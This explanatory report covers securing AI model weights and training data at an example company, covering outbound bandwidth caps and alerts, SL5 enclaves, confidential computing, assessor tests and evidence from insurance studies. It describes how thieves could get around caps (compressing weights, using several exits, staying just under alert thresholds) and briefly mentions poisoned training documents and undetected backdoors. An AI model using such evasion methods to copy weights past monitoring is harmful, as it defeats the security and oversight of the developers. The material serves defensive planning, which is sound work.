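A cap is most useful when combined with an alert. Suppose the company caps the zone at 1 megabit per second, which allows 10.8 GB per day, and sets an alert for any day on which more than 3 GB leaves. A thief who uses all the spare capacity triggers the alert in less than seven hours, with under 2% of the weights copied, which is not enough to run the model. Without the cap, the thief could pass 3 GB in 24 seconds and finish copying the weights before most on-call engineers had begun to respond.

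If nobody reads an alert sent at the start of a three-day weekend, the thief will have about a fifth of the weights by the end of the weekend. As a safeguard, software can close the outbound link when the daily total reaches 5 GB. A false alarm would interrupt the logs and charts, but the training job would continue.

Alerts on traffic volume are more dependable than software that inspects its contents, because a thief can encrypt the weights or disguise them as log entries, but they still take up space. The company should count the total volume for the whole zone as well as for each destination, or a thief could spread the copying over all the permitted connections.

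### How thieves can get around a cap

Compressing a model is the simplest way to steal it faster. At half a byte per parameter, a model usually loses some quality but remains useful, and the thief has only a quarter as much data to send as at two bytes per parameter. Signed images and allowlists make it harder to run a compression program in the strict zone, though an intruder with full control of a server may get past them. A thief can also skip this step by stealing a compressed copy that the company has already made for its own use.

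Having several exits also weakens the cap. With four links at 10 megabits per second each, a thief could move the 140 GB in under eight hours. The company should send all outbound traffic through one boundary or divide a single limit among the links. It should also look for exits that people don't think of as part of the training network, such as a storage vendor's remote-support line or the management controllers' connection to the administrators' network.

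The company may need a fast connection out of the training network to make legitimate copies of the weights. Under the retention policy in the example, six full checkpoints go to backup storage, and each would take about 84 days to cross the boundary at 1 megabit per second. Exempting backups from this limit would give a thief the same fast route, so it is better to keep the backup storage in a second room that belongs to the strict zone. The finished weights also have to reach the machines that will serve customers. Two members of staff can carry them there on an encrypted disk and record the new copy in the register of weight copies.

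If normal traffic is 2 GB a day and the alert is set at 3 GB, a patient thief can take almost 1 GB a day without triggering it, which is enough to copy the full weights in about 140 days or a compressed version in 35. A second alert on the 30-day total makes this much slower. If it triggers at 10% above the normal 60 GB, the thief can take only 6 GB a month and needs nearly two years for the full weights or about six months for a compressed copy, by which time the model may be worth less.

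The second alert works only if normal traffic is steady. When a new project doubles the volume of logs, someone has to set a new threshold. The company shouldn't let software set the threshold based on recent traffic, because a thief could then raise the volume a little each week until the stolen data looked normal.

Deletion dates also make a slow theft harder during the run. Most checkpoints last only about 12 hours, so the thief has to copy one of the weekly checkpoints or hide an extra copy inside the zone, where a search for large folders might find it. After the run, the final weights remain for as long as the company uses the model, so only the alerts limit how long the thief can take.

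A cap on outbound network traffic does not stop someone from walking out with a disk. The company has to rely on encryption, locked rooms and disabled USB ports to guard against that.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adds a hardware-enforced limit on how fast any data can leave its isolated weight enclaves. The limit is meant to make stealing the weights take unacceptably long, even if nobody detects the theft and every other defence has failed. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and any transfer too large to send under the limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

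Thiergart and colleagues want each organisation to base the cap on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The draft gives no figure, and they list the exact thresholds as an open question.

They also suggest ways to work within a low cap. An organisation can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so that the data never crosses the boundary. It can also shrink the output before it leaves, for example by sending averages instead of full results, or by removing the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A capable model inside the enclave could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside could carry out.

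The design assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that must cross the boundary. Where that isn't true, Thiergart and colleagues say the organisation needs other controls. The assumption holds for the example company during training, when 2 GB leaves the zone per day and the weights are 70 times as large. It fails once the company has a popular service, because 100 million answers a day at about 2 KB each add up to 200 GB of text, more than the size of the weights.

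Such a service needs an average of 18.5 megabits per second. With a cap of 25 megabits per second, a thief could use the spare 6.5 to copy out the weights in two days. Going faster would crowd out real answers, and customers would soon complain. With the same traffic and cap, the trillion-parameter model would take more than four weeks to steal. A company with a small model and many users therefore can't rely on a cap to protect the weights on its serving machines, and should put more effort into access limits and keeping intruders off those machines.

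### Training across several sites

The draft's rules cause a different problem for developers that train one model in several places. In the simplest arrangement, each exchange of updates between GPUs contains one number for every parameter, or 140 GB for the example model. If the company split its servers between two buildings connected by a 10-megabit-per-second link, each exchange would take 31 hours, and 10,000 training steps would take about 35 years.

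Some training methods exchange updates much less often. But if each update is as large as the weights, a link that can send an update in an hour can also send stolen weights in an hour, so the company can't slow theft by limiting the link's speed without also slowing training.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may make training across sites infeasible. The one workaround they suggest, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning with sites exchanging updates once a day on physical media. They leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states. For links between other parts of the isolated network, they require at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

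The example company has all 64 servers in one building and so has only one network boundary to control, while large developers often have several. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects securing model weights to become harder, partly because it is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others. Each site's boundary needs its own list of connections and its own cap.

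### What AI companies say they do

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had put preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights. It considered these limits more experimental than its other new measures. To set them, staff had to find out how data was leaving internal systems, which also improved their ability to detect attacks. The company expected to reach limits low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed.

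According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the limits make theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. As ai.rud.is notes, the August 2026 report still lists them among ten main controls, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. Neither the May 2025 report nor the February 2026 one gives the permitted speed, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. Anthropic also says these protections aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

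Blocking outbound traffic by default is a more recent addition. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, reports that the company's computing clusters now do this, as one result of a company-wide security effort that began in April. Fewer people and automated accounts also now have standing access to systems that contain weights. The announcement doesn't describe the exceptions to the block, and the rule's strength depends on them.

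Anthropic has also changed its mind about isolated networks. In May it doubted that they would be feasible within one to two years (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). By October 19, it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to move inference systems, which run finished models, into such environments "in the near future", but the plan doesn't mention moving training. It had given less attention to the physical security that these environments need.

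In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a co-author of RAND's analysis of weight theft, examined version 2 of the safety frameworks from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned for Security Level 2, while OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures. Either company may have changed its plans since. Nevo recommends speed limits and vetted interfaces for most people who work with weights, and isolated networks for those who need the freest access.

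### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption can make stolen files useless. RAND recommends encrypting model weights in storage and in transit between machines, with hardware-based encryption for stored copies.

Encryption leaves a gap during computation, because a GPU must multiply a model's unencrypted weights by other numbers to train or run it. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for training a large language model. An intruder with full control of an ordinary server can therefore copy the weights from memory.

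Confidential computing shrinks the area in which the weights are readable. A chip sets aside a protected region that other software on the server can't read, including the operating system and an administrator's tools. For the example company, it would work roughly like this:

1. The company encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. A server loads the approved training program into the protected region.
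3. The chip signs a statement of exactly which program it has loaded. This step is called attestation.
4. The key service compares the statement with the secure baseline and sends the key only if they match.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside the region and encrypts every checkpoint before it leaves.

An intruder who takes over the operating system would then find only encrypted data. Attestation also helps against tampering, because a server running altered training code wouldn't receive the key. It doesn't help if the approved program has a flaw that leaks the weights, or if the training data was poisoned before it arrived.

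Since the weights are still readable in the chip's computing cores and sometimes in its memory, Thiergart and colleagues want these parts physically protected against tampering, possibly with a mechanism that erases the data when it detects an attack. They also require encryption on the links between GPUs, which carry weights and updates during training. They point out that vendors don't claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, keeps data secret even from the server's main processor, but it is uncertain whether suitable chips will be on sale by the time developers need SL5.

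Nevo also lists confidential computing for AI as a subject for government-funded research. In February 2026, Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development, but chose two other projects. After measuring the effect on speed, the example company can switch on whatever protection its GPUs already offer, but it shouldn't remove any other control as a result.

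Encryption also creates keys, which a bandwidth cap can't protect. A key is typically 32 bytes long and would cross a 1-megabit link in a fraction of a millisecond. A thief who already has an encrypted checkpoint, perhaps from a lost backup disk, needs only the key to read it, and stealing the key wouldn't cause unusual traffic. The company should therefore keep its keys in dedicated hardware that releases them only to attested chips, and use a different key for each checkpoint so that a leaked key decrypts only one checkpoint.

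## Testing the controls and judging how much they protect

Any of these controls can stop working without anyone noticing. An engineer might raise the cap on outbound traffic to move a large file and forget to lower it, or a new version of the training code might skip the hash check. The example company can find such failures by having an assessor run a harmless version of each kind of attack.

Reading a company's policies is a poor substitute for testing its controls, because even a policy that describes a control perfectly doesn't prove that anyone has switched it on. Assessments of the policies can also be wrong. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026) describes an evaluation of software that compares an organisation's policies with a list of security controls. Distinguishing full from partial coverage was one of the main sources of error, and overstating coverage can give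 false assurance.

### Four tests for an assessor

| Test | What should happen | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Connect an unregistered server to the strict zone | The next hourly scan finds it, and checkpoint storage refuses its connection | Give it the name of a registered machine |
| Change one byte in a copy of a token file | A short test job refuses to start | Change the hash in the manifest too, so that only the signature is wrong |
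| Submit an unsigned model | The server refuses to load it | Sign it with the assessor's own key |
| Send out 140 GB of random numbers | An alert goes off within seven hours, and the link closes after about 11 | Send only 0.9 GB a day |

The harder versions matter because a weak control can pass the easy ones. A server that checks only whether a model has a signature will reject the unsigned file but load the one the assessor signed. The assessor should also try loading an old checkpoint with a valid signature. Another test is to add a data file that the manifest doesn't list, since some training code reads everything in a folder.

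The assessor records when the scan finds the unregistered server, when someone reads the alert, and when the server loses its connection. Hourly scans should find the server after about 30 minutes on average. The response may take much longer, so at least one test should start on a Saturday night.

The outbound test uses a file of random numbers because it contains no secrets and compression can't shrink it. The assessor sends the file to a company machine outside the strict zone. With the cap at 1 megabit per second, about 4 GB, or 3% of the file, should get out before the link closes. The slow version of the test raises the daily total from 2 GB to 2.9 GB, just below the daily alert. The 30-day alert should go off on the seventh day, so the slow test has to run at least that long to show whether the alert works.

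The assessor needs written permission. One senior manager should know about each test and be able to stop it, but the on-call staff shouldn't be told. The altered files should go to a short job on one or two servers, so that a mistake can't stop the main training run. Nobody should use real model weights or poisoned data that could corrupt a model.

A control that passes ten tests in a row could still be unreliable. If it misses 26% of servers, it has about a 5% chance of detecting a test server all ten times the company connects one. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% with the same confidence takes 59 passes in a row. Software can repeat the file and signature tests every night, so 59 passes take two months and almost no work, but connecting a physical server 59 times is harder to justify.

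This arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble real attacks. An attacker will look for a storage account that nobody tests, so people who didn't build the controls should choose some of the tests. RAND (2024) recommended that AI developers bring in outsiders to attack their systems (red-teaming). It judged that developers could adopt this and its other priorities within a year, though none was yet widely used.

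### Scores for the example company

The company can track the controls between tests with a few simple measures.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage | Discovered machines on record ÷ all discovered machines | 147 ÷ 150 = 98% |
| Verified data | Data with verified hashes ÷ all data in the manifest | 6 TB ÷ 6 TB = 100% |
| Registered copies of the weights | Copies found that are in the register ÷ all copies found | 19 ÷ 20 = 95% |
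| Time to discovery | Time of the alert − time of connection | Median of 31 minutes in ten tests |
| Days to correct drift | Date restored − date of the last clean check | Median of 1 day for 21 changes |

These are good scores, and every one of them could mislead the company. The inventory score counts only machines that the network scan found. Suppose the company's bills and purchase records list 140 machines, and the scan found 126 of them. The scan therefore found 90% of the machines on the bills. If it finds the same share of all machines, the 150 it discovered are 90% of the true total:

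estimated total = machines in the scan × machines on the bills ÷ machines on both lists = 150 × 140 ÷ 126 ≈ 167

If the company has no record of the machines the scan missed, it has recorded 147 of about 167 machines, or 88%. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method works only if the two lists miss different things. A server that a researcher rents with a personal credit card and then pauses is missing from both lists, so the true total may be higher than 167.

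Staff can also raise the score by scanning fewer networks. If the three unrecorded machines are all on the research network, and the security team stops scanning that network, coverage rises to 100%. To prevent this, the company should report which networks it scanned next to the score. It should also report the number of unrecorded machines that can read the weights, with a target of zero. A thief needs only one unregistered copy of the weights, and one such copy lowers the score in the table by only five percentage points.

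The data score has a similar weakness. The company's 6 TB of tokens would fill about 270 files of the size used for Apertus. If all 270 match the manifest, the score is 100%, even if the training job also reads an unlisted 271st file. A 1.8 MB file could hold 250 poisoned documents. The company should therefore divide by the data the job read, not by the data in the manifest.

Even the corrected score covers only changes made after the company recorded its hashes. Suppose the 12 sources are equal in size and four came with hashes that the publisher had recorded. Then the company has checked 100% of its data for changes since arrival but only 33% for changes since publication, and it should report both figures.

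Averages can hide the worst case of drift. Suppose staff corrected 18 of the 21 changed settings within one day, two within three days and the last one after 17 days, because its owner was on leave. The median is one day and the mean is about two. If the last setting was a firewall rule on a server that could read checkpoints, that one delay matters more than the other 20 combined. The measure should also include settings that are still wrong, or the company could improve its score by never fixing the difficult ones.

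### Models of how attacks could have failed

Good scores are useful only if the controls behind them prevent breaches. Some of the evidence on whether they do comes from models, which researchers use to work out what a control should stop.

The best-known analysis of how much the CIS Controls protect is CIS's own Community Defense Model. Version 2.0 (CIS, 2021) uses ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Analysts took the five most common types of attack in industry reports, listed the techniques used in each, and identified which Safeguards defend against each technique.

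By this count, the IG1 Safeguards defend against 77% of the techniques in the five attack types, and all the Safeguards together defend against 91%. For targeted intrusions, IG1 defends against 83% of the techniques. CIS found Safeguard 4.1, the secure configuration process, to be the most effective Safeguard against the five types.

The model provides little information about inventory. Help Net Security's *Cyber defense* explains that listing devices and software may not count as a defence in ATT&CK, although other Safeguards depend on it. For example, staff can use an inventory to find the machines that need a firewall rule, but only the rule blocks a technique directly.

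The percentages also count techniques rather than attacks. An attacker who finds one technique blocked can try another, so 91% coverage doesn't mean that 91% of attacks fail. The five attack types don't include data poisoning. CIS is also evaluating its own product. *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (CIS, June 2026) announced that version 3.0 would come out later that year and would show at which stage of an attack each Safeguard helps.

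Basic controls look less effective in a study of real breaches. Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) examined a British government scheme in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*. The scheme has five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and security updates. A security company gave them reports on 50 incidents, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each of the 45, they drew a tree of the events that led to the damage and marked where a control could have interrupted them.

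Firewalls and secure configuration were relevant in 39 of the 45 incidents, more than any other control, while security updates were relevant in only 19. The five basic controls would have been enough at the earliest point in the attack in 25 incidents. The other 20 needed something more, such as staff training or monitoring. Across all the trees, Badva and colleagues found 209 points where a control could have stopped the attack, and the basic controls were enough on their own at 108.

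The researchers made these judgements in hindsight, when knowing the attacker's route made it easier to see where a firewall rule would have helped. They also assumed that the control would have worked. The sample contains only breaches, so it can't show how often companies with the same controls avoided one.

### What insurance claims and field studies add

Insurers can compare companies that have a control with companies that don't. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of American insurance claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, the analysts calculated

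signal strength = probability of a claim without the control ÷ probability of a claim with it

Hardening had by far the highest signal strength, at 5.58. Tight management of administrator rights on staff computers was second at 2.92, followed by advanced protection software for individual machines at 2.23. Patching serious flaws within seven days scored 2.19.

The question about hardening was whether the company's tools "enforce and redeploy configuration settings", which means putting a setting back after someone changes it. A company with a written baseline that nobody enforces would have to answer no. For the example company, the result is therefore better evidence for correcting drift than for writing a baseline.

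A few claims could change the 5.58 figure substantially, because 96% of the companies said they had this control. If 1,000 companies had answered, 40 would have said no. If seven of those 40 made a claim, compared with 30 of the other 960, the ratio would be 5.6. With four claims among the 40, it would be 3.2. The answers are also self-reported, and companies that want insurance have a reason to say yes.

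Marsh McLennan also analysed each control separately, so some of the 5.58 may be due to other things that companies enforcing their settings probably do well, such as hiring more security staff. Requiring a second login factor only for administrators had no measurable benefit, but companies that also required it for remote access and sensitive data were 1.4 times less likely to make a claim.

Woods and Seymour (*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, 2024) looked for results that several studies agreed on. Both work for the cyber insurer Coalition, whose data are part of the review. They took 128 measured effects from 18 studies of real organisations, 11 from industry and seven from universities. Reducing what attackers can reach, which includes hardening and closing network ports, was consistently the most effective measure, followed by fast patching.

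The review also includes an example of misleading correlation. In one study, 69% of ransomware victims with a second login factor paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login factor doesn't help recover encrypted files, so the difference probably comes from something else, such as better security overall. In a study of web-hosting companies, size alone explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

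Woods and Seymour also criticise an earlier model of the British scheme, in which the controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the flaws that affected four imaginary companies. Its researchers picked the flaws at random and assumed prompt patching, but real attackers choose the flaws that work best, and many companies patch late.

More recent figures support this. CIS (2026) summarises Verizon's 2026 study of more than 22,000 breaches, in which attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of cases and through misused credentials in 13%. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of critical flaws in 2025, and the median fix took 43 days, nearly as long as the example company's whole run. A later Marsh McLennan report, quoted by TechIntelPro, found that phishing-resistant login methods make a breach 9% less likely than standard second factors do. Scott Stransky, who leads the team responsible,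 says companies must manage controls properly as well as deploy them.

None of these insurers or researchers could randomly assign companies to harden their systems or not, so they haven't measured how much of the difference hardening causes. Hardening very likely causes some of it, because nobody can break into a service that isn't running. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from CACR, a research centre at Indiana University, describes how hard it was to gather whatever systematic studies exist.

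None of the studies measured the effect in an AI training environment. That would be difficult, because companies have disclosed very few thefts from AI data centres and a successful backdoor might never be discovered. Training clusters run much of the same software as the companies in the insurance data, so hardening should help against ordinary break-ins there too. That reasoning doesn't extend to poisoning through public sources, which requires no break-in.

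### RAND's SL3 proposal and NIST's overlays

RAND's 2024 benchmarks described what each security level might involve, but were intended as guidelines, not as requirements that an auditor could enforce. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on August 25, 2026, turns one of those levels into 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible and are meant to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders.

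RAND's 262 controls can't be compared directly with CIS's 153 Safeguards, because one Safeguard may combine several requirements. More importantly, CIS starts with the devices and software that any organisation has, so the example company has to interpret the text broadly to include checkpoints. RAND starts with the weights, and a company can't meet its standard without including them in its inventory. RAND also designed its controls to defend against insiders from the outset. However, controls for protecting weights won't do much about poisoned text from a public website.

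RAND expects a company to need six to 12 months to introduce the controls in stages. The example company could complete four to eight 46-day training runs in that time, so the order of the controls matters. It could begin with those that reduce the number of copies and readers of the weights, because they also make the remaining controls easier to apply.

NIST's overlays will take longer. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls tailored to a particular purpose. NIST is drawing on the same government catalogue as RAND and plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

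NIST planned to publish the overlays for comment one at a time, starting early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of an introduction and the first overlay, on using and fine-tuning predictive AI, and asked for comments by February 13. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (NIST, 2025), listed no finished overlay as of its January 8, 2026 update.

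The overlay for AI developers will be the most relevant to training. NIST wants it to connect the catalogue with its existing advice on secure AI development and on preventing misuse of powerful models, but says the resources for this are pending (NIST, 2025). A finished overlay could give auditors AI-specific wording, which CIS's text lacks. It would still be voluntary, since NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

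### How OpenAI and Anthropic rate

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and notes that Reuters could not verify it. The accounts of the report don't identify the assessors or what they tested.

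Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

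Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Protothema reported. Anthropic said that countering advanced state attackers would take more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* adds that Anthropic pointed to its six-week delay in training its next model, its transfer of dozens of employees to security work, and stricter limits on the computers used for development. The report contains no evidence that anyone has stolen either company's models.

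A rating slightly below SL3 would mean that even insiders and organised criminals might succeed. The example company has far fewer security staff than OpenAI or Anthropic, so it would be optimistic to assume that completing the CIS Safeguards brings it to their level, although having only one building and 64 servers makes it easier to secure.

### Attackers who would pass every test

Authorised insiders can steal the weights without triggering any of the four tests. The example company sends two employees to carry the finished weights to its serving machines on an encrypted disk. If both agree to make a second copy, they can do so using registered machines and signed files, without sending anything over the capped network link. The register would show only the one new copy that was expected.

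CIS calculates that IG1 covers 86% of the techniques used in insider misuse, while RAND doesn't expect even SL2 to stop insiders. These assessments can both be right, because an insider who is allowed to read the weights needs only one technique that the controls leave open, and reading files with a valid login is hard to forbid. RAND therefore recommends reducing the number of authorised people and running a programme to detect insider threats.

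Capable states can find flaws that no update has fixed. RAND estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance. A company that passes every test by an ordinary assessor has learned little about how well its controls would protect it against such states.

States may also get access to equipment before the company does. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, which concluded that all the leading AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. Many important components come mostly or entirely from China. An inventory would list a compromised component with its correct serial number and mark it as approved. Gladstone also heard of an attack on a large American company's AI data centre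 in which someone stole intellectual property, but didn't say whether it included model weights.

People can plant text at trusted public sources without attacking the company. If they do so before the publisher records the hashes, the scores in the table don't change.

### Basic controls first, or false confidence

The main reason to start with basic controls is that attackers use the easiest route available. A state agency that knows of a secret flaw in a GPU driver has no reason to risk revealing it if the company's job scheduler has no login. Most advanced measures also depend on the basic ones. For example, a company can't move all its weights into an isolated enclave if it doesn't know where the copies are.

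Basic controls also have the best evidence behind them, though that evidence comes from other kinds of company. Little of the work is wasted if the company later wants stronger security. In a study on protecting AI developers' research secrets, RAND found that the measures at its lower security levels align closely with ordinary good practice in the industry.

Critics can accept all of this and still worry that, once the company finishes the list, a director who sees "98% of machines on record" and "100% of data verified" may conclude that the weights are safe and the data are clean, and approve less money for the harder work. Customers and regulators may draw the same conclusion from a certificate. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* partly supports this view. It concludes that how well a company runs a control matters more than whether it has one, and that laws requiring particular controls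 are therefore unlikely to reduce risk.

The company can act on both arguments, because the first is about what to do and the second is about what to believe afterwards. It should put the basic controls in place first, because skipping them would leave it open to criminals as well as states. It should also report the results of the harder tests along with its CIS scores, and name the attackers that neither covers. If its next model would be worth a state's effort to steal, a good CIS score isn't enough reason to start training it.
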